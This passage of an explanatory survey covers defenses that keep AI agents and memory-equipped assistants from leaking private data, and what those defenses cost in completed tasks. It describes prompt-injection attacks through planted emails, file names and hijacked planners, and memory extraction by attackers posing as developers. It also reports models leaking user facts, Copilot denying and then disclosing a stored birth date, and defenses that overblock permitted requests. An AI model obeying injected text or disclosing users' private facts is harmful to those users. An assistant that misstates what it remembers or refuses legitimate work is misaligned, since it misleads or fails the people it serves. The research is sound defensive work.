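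In a test of Conseca, researchers planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out any actions requested in urgent emails. A fixed policy that allowed everything but deletion didn't stop inappropriate forwarding, and one that forbade all changes kept the agent from completing any of the 20 tasks. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, but the policy check doesn't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection.

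Conseca's main weakness appears when a user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca can't predict what to allow in this case, because the policy model can't read the email. The model has to guess, and if it allows too much, whoever wrote the email can choose the agent's actions.

Giving the policy model more context would improve its guesses but also give attackers more ways to influence it. If it can read colleagues' addresses, it can limit email to one team instead of the whole company, but an address can be long enough to contain an instruction. The prototype also trusts file names, though a file saved from an email may keep the name its sender gave it.

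Alice's policy restricts the sender, recipient and subject line but not the body of the email, so an urgent reply to a colleague could include her diagnosis. Conseca also checks each action separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this by hijacking the planner. The planner could then predict what the policy allows and propose actions that look harmless individually but do harm together.

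Stanley and colleagues tested Conseca alongside GAAP and found that Conseca blocked a harmless network scan that the task required and let through a social security number disguised as a phone number. However, the test put Conseca at a disadvantage. Because GAAP treats the user's request as untrusted, the researchers withheld it from Conseca's policy model, although the original design depends on it. With the request, Conseca might have allowed the scan, but it probably still would have missed the disguised number, because a rule that allows a phone number in an email can't distinguish a real one from a social security number in the same format.

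In Conseca, a program enforces the policy reliably, but nothing guarantees that the policy is right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes judging this by whether the policy matches the user's instructions for every action in every situation the agent could reach. No program can fully check this, because the instructions are ambiguous. Terms such as "sensitive" also depend on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express.

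### Labels apply to items, norms to meaning

Even a policy written by someone who knew everything about the user would have to refer to particular items of data, and one item can reveal another. If a restaurant is allowed to see an email address that contains the user's name and birth year, a label that hides the name and age doesn't stop the restaurant from learning them.

Several permitted items can also reveal a fact when combined. Joining their labels doesn't prevent this, because if the restaurant may read each item, it may also read the combination. Lahjouji and Colaco identify inference from combined items and inference across sessions as the two least-protected risks in agent privacy. Information-flow control is the only mechanism they found that covers both. It can record what each recipient has already received, but someone still has to decide which combinations reveal too much.

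Label-based rules struggle with paraphrase because labels usually depend on where data came from. A clinic's letter about the user's depression may be labeled as readable only by the user and their doctor. A friend's email saying "I hope the new pills are lifting your mood" conveys much the same fact, but a system that labels data by source would treat it as ordinary correspondence. Tracking can preserve the letter's label when the agent rewords it, but it doesn't connect the letter to the friend's email.

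Labels can also be too strict because they don't account for what a sentence reveals. Suppose a landlord requires tenants to earn at least three times the rent. The agent reads the user's payslips and bank statements, which the landlord isn't allowed to see, and writes "The applicant meets your income requirement." This sentence reveals little beyond what the landlord needs to know, but the system blocks it because it inherits the labels of the payslips and bank statements. Releasing it requires declassification, so a person or a program has to judge that this sentence is harmless when others from the same documents would not be.

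### When the agent has read mixed data

The landlord's sentence did depend on the restricted documents, but labels can also spread to text that didn't use the labeled data. This over-labeling occurs because the system assumes that everything a model has read influenced everything it writes. Coarse labels make this worse. Flowsh, for example, gives each file a single label, so one private line restricts the use of the whole file.

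*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that every item a program inserts into a prompt influences the model's output. In code from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories, 12% to 14% of the inserted items did not. The assumption is therefore usually right for a single model call, but agents make many calls in a row, and one unnecessary label can block every later message.

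One remedy is to keep only the labels of data that mattered. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, first have the model answer using all the documents. Their system then looks for a less restrictive label under which the answer would hold up almost as well:

quality with all documents − quality with only the documents the label allows ≤ λ

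Quality is measured by the probability the model assigns to its original answer, and λ is the largest drop in quality the developer will accept. Suppose the agent has read about an allergy it may share with the restaurant and a diagnosis it must keep private. The system removes the diagnosis, and the original answer, "a table for two, one peanut allergy", remains about as probable as before. The system then runs the model again without the diagnosis and sends the new message under the less restrictive label.

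Because of the second run, wrongly dropping a document can make the message worse but can't leak that document, even if an attacker caused the mistake. Only the choice of which documents to drop still depends on the restricted ones. In tests on news articles with Llama 2 models, the method found a less restrictive label in 39% to 57% of the cases where one existed. In about a fifth of the cases where it relaxed a label, it had dropped something the answer needed. The number of combinations to try can also grow exponentially with the number of different labels.

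Other methods avoid the second run by estimating how much each input influenced the output. *GIF* (2026) measures how much the output would change if the model's internal representation of a passage changed slightly. Xu and colleagues prove that measures like this can fail when the model is confident, because the measured influence contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the word the model chose. If a diagnosis makes the model 99.9% certain to ask for a quiet corner, the factor is 0.001, and the diagnosis appears not to matter even though it determined the output. Testing a passage's influence by removing it can also fail, because the same fact may appear elsewhere in the context.

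Their own tool, Sightline, examines the model's attention, which passes information between tokens in a transformer. It learns from annotated examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model used an item. With a target of missing at most 1% of real influences, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels. It removed about half in a test with an agent.

An error by Sightline is more serious than an error by the method with a second run, because Sightline removes a label from text that may contain the private data. If it has an independent 1% chance of missing each real influence, the chance of at least one miss in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 1% is also an average over calls similar to those used for calibration, so it may not hold when a third party deliberately writes unusual messages.

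Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, keep the strict labels and give a blocked agent ways to continue. Since reading more data can never lift a block on sending, their system offers three main alternatives:

- **Approval of a single call.** An authority approves the exact message and recipient, and the approval can't be reused.
- **A cleaned copy.** An approved program removes the restricted details and gives the result a new label.
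- **A temporary branch.** A separate copy of the agent reads the restricted data and returns only a value from a fixed list, such as "yes" or "no". The main agent keeps its earlier label.

A branch could read the user's therapy schedule and report whether eight o'clock is free. The main agent could then keep writing to the restaurant about other things. But the "yes" keeps its own label, so sending it to someone who isn't allowed to see the schedule still requires approval. A fixed rule, a person or another language model can give that approval.

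### Where the judgment ends up

All these systems need a judgment about what is appropriate. They differ in where they put it.

| System | Judgment that remains | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| AirGapAgent | The minimizer decides which data the task needs | Before the conversation |
| Privacy Conductor | A person decides who may read each document | Before any request |
| Conseca | A model decides which actions the task calls for | At the start of the task |
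| FlowSeal | A checker decides whether a draft reveals a protected record | Before each message to an unfamiliar recipient |
| GAAP | The user decides whether a recipient may have an item | When the agent first tries to send it |
| APPA | An authority decides whether to make an exception | After a block |

Rules therefore can't replace judgment, because appropriate sharing depends on context. But that doesn't mean the model in the conversation should do the judging. Defenders of isolation can reply that a judgment is safer when it's made before the attacker speaks or where the attacker can't see it. A minimizer makes mistakes, but a restaurant can't cause more of them by asking again or inventing a better story. A person can also review a policy in advance and correct it.

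Hiding the reasons for a decision also limits what an attacker can learn from a refusal. Shim and colleagues designed FlowSeal's checker to give no explanation, to avoid leaking information about the protected records. Conseca gives the planner its reasons, which help an uncompromised planner find an acceptable action but could also help a hijacked one find a gap in the policy.

Judging early what data an agent may share works best for routine tasks such as booking a table, where the necessary data is predictable. It works less well when the task is vague. If a user says only "plan my trip", the judge has to allow a lot of data or risk making the agent useless, and a dishonest travel company can collect everything allowed without deceiving anyone. Early judgment also loses its advantage if the attacker wrote some of the material it is based on, such as a file name that Conseca trusts.

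It fails outright when only the third party can supply the deciding fact, as with the question about blood thinners. The system can refuse, which may endanger the patient, or pass the question to the user, as AirGapAgent does. If it asks the user, the third party's explanation still reaches the person making the decision.

Software could check part of that explanation outside the conversation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using authenticated sources to justify narrow exceptions. For example, a clinic could sign its messages so that the system can verify who is asking. A signature would stop a stranger from posing as the clinic, but the clinic itself could still ask for more than it needs.

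## What does isolation cost in completed tasks and user effort?

When an agent's rules don't fit the situation, the agent either fails at something its user wanted or has to stop and ask. Researchers have measured both, mostly on AgentDojo, whose 97 user tasks are set in simulated versions of an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. In one travel task, the user wants a room at a particular Paris hotel if its rating is above 4.

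Stanley and colleagues compared several systems using GPT-5, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's o1, and Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol. The table gives their results from tests without an attacker. A dash means the researchers did not report a figure.

| Protection | Model and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Questions to the user | Time and price |
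|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, up to 10 attempts | GPT-5, AgentDojo | 80.1% | 71.0% | – | – |
| CaMeL, one attempt | GPT-5, AgentDojo | 80.1% | 64.6% | – | – |
| GAAP | GPT-5, AgentDojo | 80.1% | 64.6% | – | – |
| Judge model | GPT-5, AgentDojo | 80.1% | 69.8% | – | – |
| Conseca | GPT-5, AgentDojo | 80.1% | 45.3% | – | – |
| GAAP | GPT-5, 20 other tasks | 81.0% | 76.0% | 39 in total | 13% slower, 22% cheaper |
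| Judge model | GPT-5, 20 other tasks | 81.0% | 75.0% | – | – |
| Conseca | GPT-5, 20 other tasks | 81.0% | 72.0% | 5 in total | – |
| FIDES | o1, AgentDojo | 84% | 61% | None | – |
| Flowsh, perfect approver | GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 office tasks | 96.1% | 88.2% | 1.2 per completed task | 25% slower |
| Flowsh, no approver | GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 office tasks | 94.1% | 58.8% | None | 22% slower |

When CaMeL's program crashes, CaMeL sends the error to the model and runs a new program, up to ten times. These retries raised its score by 6.4 percentage points, but outside a simulation, a new program might pay a bill that the crashed one had already paid. GAAP runs without such retries and completed the same number of tasks as CaMeL did with one attempt.

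Conseca's 45.3% probably overstates how much it reduces task completion, since it again had to work without the user's request and rejected many harmless calls. GAAP's small loss on the 20 other tasks is also uncertain, since five percentage points is only five of 100 runs.

CaMeL's results vary even more between research teams. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, and it completed only 29 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a user's own device. CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks on average, compared with 59.4% for the unprotected agent. With one model, 68% of runs produced no working program. Someone who runs a small model at home to keep data away from a company's servers may therefore lose far more completed tasks to this kind of isolation than the GPT-5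 results suggest.

### Why protected agents fail

The largest losses come from tasks where the agent must read something before it knows what to do next. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether they require this, and the table shows their classification alongside the results with o1.

| Setting | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads | Completed by the unprotected agent | Completed by FIDES |
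|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Once the agent has read an untrusted file, FIDES stops it from scheduling a payment, since an attacker could have written the file. The task then fails, which Costa and colleagues count as the system working as intended. Under the policies they used, even a perfect model should complete only 56.2% of the banking tasks, which is the score FIDES got. The match is partly luck, because an agent can sometimes pass an AgentDojo task by guessing. In one travel task, an agent that couldn't see any reviews still picked a well-rated hotel.

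Better models reduce only part of the loss. Hiding data in variables makes an agent's work harder, even when nothing is blocked. With GPT-4o, the variables lowered FIDES's task completion rate by about 24 percentage points on average across the four settings, and turning on the policy checks lowered it by another 11. With o1, a stronger reasoner, the drops were 6 points from the variables and 17 from the checks. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes with variables, but it still cannot complete a task that the policy forbids.

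CaMeL fails at tasks like these too, but GAAP can do some of them. In one test, a file contained instructions to get a restaurant's menu and order a coffee. GAAP asked for permission to share the file with the model's provider, then completed the order.

Blocking a harmless call can also end a task. The judge model in Stanley and colleagues' test blocked a request for weather alerts, possibly because of the word "alert". It also allowed Wikipedia searches about five former US presidents, then blocked one about Barack Obama. Such errors are more likely to occur in longer tasks. If a system has an independent 95% chance of allowing each necessary call, a task that needs ten calls succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

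Incomplete tool descriptions cause more mundane failures. CaMeL's program has to process tool replies whose format isn't known when the program is written, and AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't specify it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed descriptions of these formats to reach reasonable utility, but describes adding them as modest, one-time work for developers. In GAAP, missing annotations lead to questions too broad for a user to answer sensibly.

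### Questions instead of failures

An agent can finish many blocked tasks if someone approves the blocked step. Kim and colleagues measured this by running each of their 17 office tasks three times. Flowsh completed 30 of 51 runs without an approver and 45 with one who always decided correctly. The improvement came from tasks that combined untrusted and private data, where completed runs rose from 6 to 21 out of 27. The other 24 runs succeeded either way. A booking that involves both a stranger's messages and the user's health details combines untrusted and private data, so it is the kind of task that benefits from an approver.

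Isolation can reduce the number of approvals a user has to give, compared with an agent that asks before every important action. When Kolluri and colleagues ran such an agent on AgentDojo with o3-mini, it needed 48.2 approvals over the whole benchmark. Asking only when an action broke an information-flow rule reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. Kim and colleagues found a bigger difference between Flowsh, which needed 1.2 approvals per completed task, and an agent in a permissive sandbox, which needed 6.7 because it had to ask about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe.

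GAAP starts with no permissions, so it prompts the user often at first. Over its 20 test tasks, it interrupted the user 58 times when the researchers erased its permissions after each task and 39 times when they kept them. It groups requests, so those 39 interruptions covered 55 permissions. Saved permissions should prevent more interruptions if a user keeps dealing with the same airline or food delivery service, but a new restaurant will always require new answers.

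Conseca interrupted the user only five times over the same tasks because it decides more on its own. A low count alone doesn't show that a system is better, since a system can reach zero by allowing or refusing everything.

### Does approval by habit protect anyone?

Asking the user helps only if the user reads the question. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes older research, which found that few phone users paid attention to permission screens when installing apps and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. The research also found that the effect of security warnings depended strongly on their design. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) compares repeated agent approvals to cookie banners, which many people dismiss without reading.

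People who use agents show signs of the same habit. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the action would do. For example, approving the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code is in that script.

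Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Most of the actions they approved may have deserved approval, so judging whether users are careless requires knowing how often they approve harmful actions.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Some participants approved every action themselves. Others had a model handle the actions it judged safe and pass the rest to them. A third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending,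 deleting and reading private data.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Approval when asked about an excessive action | Excessive actions blocked | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model, then user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Participants who saw the most prompts approved the fewest excessive actions, the opposite of what simple prompt fatigue would produce. But 18 prompts in a couple of minutes is a poor test of fatigue that may take weeks to develop. The comparison also has a selection problem, because people who had their own rules saw only the actions they had set to "ask".

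Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already working. Participants who set their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions but felt no less in control than the others, so a user's confidence in a permission system is poor evidence that it protects them.

The protection a system like GAAP provides depends largely on the user's attention. If a user approves 40% of inappropriate requests, 40% of those disclosures go through. If the user approves everything, GAAP only records what leaked. A careless approval also covers later requests. Refusals persist too, so once the user refuses to share an item with a restaurant, that restaurant can't get it by asking again.

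Approval by habit therefore protects almost nobody, but approval can still be useful when questions are rare and specific. Flowsh comes close to this. In 39 of the 45 attacks that reached the model, Flowsh's first question was about the attack, so the user hadn't already had to approve harmless actions. But the test used an approver who never made a mistake, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the questions help real people decide.

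*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that in commercial agents, the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control. Limiting what an action can affect also reduces the need for prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. An "always allow" button also reduces prompts, but it does so by giving the agent more access.

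### Data withheld from the right people

An agent that completes its tasks may still refuse data to someone who should have it. Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal and several other defenses for this problem. They first made harmless requests that required no sensitive data, such as a co-parent's request for general advice on supporting the other parent's mental health. They then made legitimate requests for sensitive data, with an owner who consented whenever the agent asked.

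| Defense | Harmless requests fulfilled | Authorized data released |
|---|---|---|
| Consent rule in the prompt | 75.9% | 63.2% |
| State machine in the prompt | 44.7% | 66.6% |
| Prompt from extended search | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| Language-model firewall on outgoing text | 25.1% | 85.6% |
| FlowSeal | 72.4% | 32.7% |

FlowSeal handled harmless requests nearly as well as the best prompt, but released only about half as much authorized data as the three prompts. If a new specialist asked for a patient's medication list, an agent like this would often fail to send it, even though the patient would have agreed.

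Shim and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent asking for consent less often under FlowSeal, 0.71 times per run compared with 0.92 to 1.01 under the three prompts. This may not be the full explanation, because the agent asked about a quarter less often but released about half as much. Either way, testing only harmless requests would have made FlowSeal's drawbacks look much smaller than they are.

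Another version of FlowSeal, whose checker blocked everything meant for an unfamiliar recipient, had zero utility. This was partly because every recipient in the simulation was unfamiliar and the data owners ignored all requests for consent. Real owners would answer some requests, but the result shows how much blocking by default depends on someone being available to make exceptions.

### Delay and price

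GAAP took 13% longer than the unprotected agent on its 20 tasks, including up to 20 seconds per task to analyze the program. Running the full set cost $0.52, compared with $0.67 for the unprotected agent. An ordinary agent sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step, while GAAP usually needs the model to write only one program of about 100 lines. GPT-5's output tokens cost eight times as much as its input tokens, so writing the long program offsets part of the saving.

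Flowsh took 17% to 34% longer than the permissive sandbox and used 17% to 55% more tokens, depending on the tasks and whether anyone could approve actions. When Shim and colleagues attacked agents through shared documents, FlowSeal raised the cost per run from $0.092 to $0.109, mainly because the agent kept rewriting messages that the checker had blocked.

Other designs have much higher overhead. In the tests by Xu, Liu and Nakayama, CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the unprotected agent, because the small models repeatedly had to repair their programs. *AgentSys* (2026) found that on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, CaMeL used more than twice as many tokens as either Progent or DRIFT, two other system-level defenses.

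Protecting agents that operate a computer through the screen can be especially expensive. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), running 17 such tasks with up to five attempts each cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. FIDES read 51.7 million input tokens, compared with 1.8 million for the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues had not optimized FIDES for efficiency, and they suggest combining several questions about hidden data into one.

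### The price of the alternatives

The unprotected agent in these tests is a fair baseline for someone willing to rely on the model's training alone. Someone who wants more protection will usually have to accept fewer completed tasks, whichever approach they choose. On AgentDojo, the judge model lowered the task completion rate by 10.3 percentage points, slightly more than CaMeL with retries did and less than GAAP did. On the 20 other tasks, it completed about as many as GAAP but stopped fewer attacks.

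Prompts can also reduce task completion. The state-machine prompt fulfilled far fewer harmless requests than FlowSeal did. The simpler consent-rule prompt fulfilled slightly more than FlowSeal, but both prompts leaked much more under the newer attacks. AirGapAgent's isolation reduced task completion by about 8 to 11 percentage points.

A defense that reduces an agent's task completion more doesn't necessarily protect user data better. *Ajar* (2026) ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks with and without each of several defenses and measured how much unnecessary access each defense left open. Two defenses left nearly the same amount open, but one reduced the agent's task completion rate by 37 percentage points more than the other.

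## How can an assistant with lasting memory keep contexts apart?

Benchmarks such as AgentDojo give an agent a fixed set of records and one task at a time. Many everyday assistants remember earlier conversations, so the personal data available to them grows with use. A detail that a user shares in March to get medical advice may still be available in June, when the user asks for help with a letter to their employer.

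### How a remark becomes a memory

Memory usually consists of short statements about the user, such as "The user is vegetarian", which software extracts from conversations. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT may extract them after each turn, and Claude may do so at the end of a session. The software stores the statements as text and puts them into the context window of later conversations, without changing the model itself.

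The simplest method inserts every stored statement into every prompt. Similarity retrieval is more selective. An embedding model converts each memory, m, and the user's request, q, into lists of numbers, e(m) and e(q), that represent their meaning. Software then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = e(m) · e(q) ÷ (‖e(m)‖ × ‖e(q)‖)

Only memories that score above a threshold go into the prompt.

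Suppose a user asks about the side effects of an antidepressant, and the software stores "The user has taken sertraline for depression since March." Three months later, the user asks for a letter to their manager explaining some missed deadlines and requesting a later start time. If the software inserts every memory into the prompt, it includes the diagnosis. Similarity retrieval may also select the diagnosis, because depression is obviously connected to missed deadlines. The diagnosis might score 0.6 and the user's morning school run 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would then select the diagnosis and drop the school run, which the user would have been happy to give as a reason. The model would have only one good explanation, so it may write, "I have been receiving treatment for depression since March."

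Nobody has attacked or deceived the assistant. The similarity score measures whether a memory is related to the request, not whether the manager should know about it. A user who reads the draft can delete the sentence, but not if the agent sends the email without showing it to them first.

Memories can also reach outsiders through web searches, before the assistant writes anything. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as dietary preferences, to improve a search.

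### The CIMemories test

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make this kind of mistake. They invented ten people and gave each three life events, such as a divorce or a promotion. A language model wrote up to seven facts per event in each of nine domains, including health, finance, law and housing. Each profile had about 147 facts, one per memory.

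The researchers also wrote 49 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying for a loan from a bank's loan officer. GPT-5 judged whether each fact was necessary or inappropriate for each task. It made each judgment ten times in the role of each of three people, whose attitudes to privacy ranged from very protective to unconcerned. The test counted only facts on which all the judgments agreed. On average, a task had about 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones.

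Each model received all of a person's memories and wrote a message for each task, five times over. A judge model counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated its entire value, so hints and partial disclosures didn't count. The two main measures were:

violation rate = facts revealed at least once where inappropriate ÷ facts inappropriate in at least one task

completeness = average share of a task's necessary facts that the message includes

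| Model | Violation rate, five runs | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The violation rate counts a fact as leaked if it leaks even once, so it rises with use. GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, or about 14 of a person's 147 facts. Running each task five times raised it to 25.1%, or about 37 facts, because the model leaked different facts on different runs of the same prompt. The 25.1% figure overstates the exposure of someone who generates five drafts and sends one, but it is a better guide for an agent that writes similar messages every week.

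The leaks included a divorce case number in a message to a human resources department, a suspended nursing license in a letter to a landlord, and a withheld bonus in a message to an emergency room. Models often chose the right domain but not the right facts within it. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but over five runs it also revealed 14.3% of the inappropriate ones.

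Stricter privacy prompts reduced GPT-5's violations but also reduced completeness. Violations rose with the number of inappropriate facts in memory, even when the necessary facts did not change. A user's risk therefore grows with the length of their history, even if their requests stay the same.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 had an advantage because it also produced the labels. Tamber and colleagues reran the test in 2026 with new labels from GPT-5.5. Their privacy training lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's violation rate from 33.4% to 25.4% and raised its completeness from 32.6% to 35.6%. Training can also weaken privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that brought up an inheritance dispute in a visa application after developers had fine-tuned it for helpfulness.

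Pulipaka and colleagues tested slightly newer models on a related problem, in which a memory from one part of a user's life inappropriately affects an answer about another. Because the answer goes to the user, the test measures whether models can ignore a memory, not whether they disclose it to outsiders. A case counted as misuse if any of three answers failed.

| Model | Misused an irrelevant memory | Failed to use a relevant one fully |
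|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4.0% |

The median misuse rate across 18 models was 53% on cases the researchers had sought out for their difficulty. GPT-5.2's low rate shows that a model can learn to ignore most irrelevant memories, though GPT-5.2 also overlooked more of the useful ones.

### Extracting memories by asking

Other people may be able to query an assistant's memory, for example because they share the account or wrote a document that the assistant reads. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) tests agents against an attacker who can send messages but can't open the memory store. The attacker asks for a secret directly, asks what the agent recalls about the user, or poses as a developer who needs a debugging report. The attacker then repeats these attempts after the agent is told to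 forget the secret.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited commercial assistants in June and July 2026. They created free accounts for two invented people with 83 personal attributes each and mentioned the attributes in ordinary conversations, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They then deleted the chat history, looked at the memory settings and asked about each attribute. After that, they deleted the memories as well, waited 48 hours and asked again.

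| Assistant | Attributes stored | Attributes visible in the memory settings | Direct answers that revealed an attribute after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

A user who checks the settings may see only part of what the assistant can recall. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary is only a high-level view. Asking the assistant is not a reliable check either. Copilot denied knowing a user's date of birth when researchers asked directly, then disclosed it in response to a more manipulative prompt.

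The researchers used unusual values to make lucky guesses unlikely, so some data was probably still there 48 hours after deletion. But OpenAI warns that deletion can take time to spread through its systems, so 48 hours may have been too short to tell whether the data would eventually be removed.

Pasted text can also put data into memory. The researchers pasted emails and documents that contained phrases such as "remember this", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The share of attributes stored rose to 65.1% for Copilot and 47.0% for Claude. Claude had stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers or email addresses, from ordinary conversation, but it stored half of those in pasted text.

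Jarin and colleagues also had Gemini send emails to an outside recipient. In 31.9% of its responses to prompts designed to draw out stored facts, Gemini sent the recipient an attribute that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation. The emails revealed 59 different attributes, including a home address and a miscarriage. The other assistants didn't send emails on their own in this setup, so the test doesn't show that Gemini is less discreet than they are.

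### Judging relevance at retrieval

One remedy is to keep irrelevant memories out of the prompt, much as a minimizer selects records before an agent communicates with a third party. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this by raising the similarity threshold from 0 to 0.6. Misuse of irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use relevant ones rose from 20% to 97%, which left the assistant with practically no memory.

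Another approach had a second language model choose which memories to include. This reduced misuse from 50% to 31% but raised failures to use relevant memories from 19% to 27%. The second model excluded far fewer useful memories because it can reason about a request, but it still let through more than half of the problem cases.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao et al., 2026) kept every memory in the prompt but grouped the memories under headings such as "health" and "employment". When a classifier could add its own headings, misuse fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and failures to use relevant memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. This improvement is easy to make, but the headings are only text, so the model can still read the diagnosis under "health" while it writes to the manager.

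### Separate stores

A stricter design gives each area of life its own memory, so a conversation about work never has access to health records. IsolateGPT gives each app its own memory. ChatGPT has several settings with a similar purpose, which the table describes based on OpenAI's page.

| Setting | What it keeps apart | What can still cross |
|---|---|---|
| Project-only memory | Chats in a project and chats outside it can't reference each other | Anything within the same project |
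| Locked chat | New messages don't personalize regular chats | Regular memories can enter the locked chat, and memories from before the lock remain in use |
| Temporary chat | The chat doesn't create or update memories | Existing memories can enter, unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" at the start |
| "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less often | The original chat, file or email remains |

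Project-only memory has the clearest boundary. Willison's *ChatGPT release notes* quotes OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT "won't carry anything from the project into future chats" outside the project. If the user in the earlier example had asked about sertraline in a health project with this setting, the diagnosis should not be available for the letter. Locked chats keep new messages from reaching other chats, but the assistant can still bring an older diagnosis into a locked chat about work.

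"Don't mention this again" is much weaker. OpenAI promises fewer references and not removal, so the protection depends on the assistant's behavior.

Even for projects, OpenAI describes what the boundary does but not how its software enforces it. Software that excludes outside memories before it builds the prompt would provide real isolation, but an instruction to ignore them would not. Jarin and colleagues tested deletion but not projects, so their audit doesn't show which method OpenAI uses. A project also doesn't keep data from OpenAI itself. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI turns its newer memory system off by default and tells users not to enter protected patient information while using that system. The contract that covers patient data doesn't extend to this feature, even when users choose project-only memory.

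Separation can also keep the assistant from using memories that would help. A user with a severe nut allergy would want the assistant to remember it when booking a flight, but in a travel project with its own memory, the assistant can't recall an allergy mentioned only elsewhere. The user has to repeat it in every project where it matters and may forget one. Useful answers also often combine several memories. In PersistBench, 78 of the 100 cases that tested helpful recall required more than one memory, though not always from different parts of the user's life.

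### Labels on each memory

Labels allow one shared store to apply different limits to each fact. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes labeling each memory with its audience, meaning everyone who was in the conversation where the assistant learned it. Before building a prompt, software checks who can see the current conversation. With V for the current viewers and Aud(m) for the memory's audience, it includes the memory m only if:

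V ⊆ Aud(m)

The assistant can recall a fact only if everyone who can see the current chat was also present when it recorded the fact. Suppose the user mentions a diagnosis in a private chat and a planned vacation in a chat that includes their manager. When the manager is present again, the assistant can recall the vacation but not the diagnosis. When the user is alone, it can recall both. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public memories.

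No forbidden fact entered the prompt in any of Liu's 79 synthetic scenarios, which confirms that the software applies the rule. The rule makes such leaks impossible if the list of viewers is correct.

However, the rule doesn't keep the diagnosis out of the letter to the manager. The user asks for the letter in a private chat, where they are the only viewer, so the rule allows the diagnosis into the prompt. To exclude it, the system would also have to count the manager as a viewer, but it would then exclude the school run too if the user had mentioned it only in private. Liu accepts this overblocking because deciding which private facts the manager may know would require judging their content.

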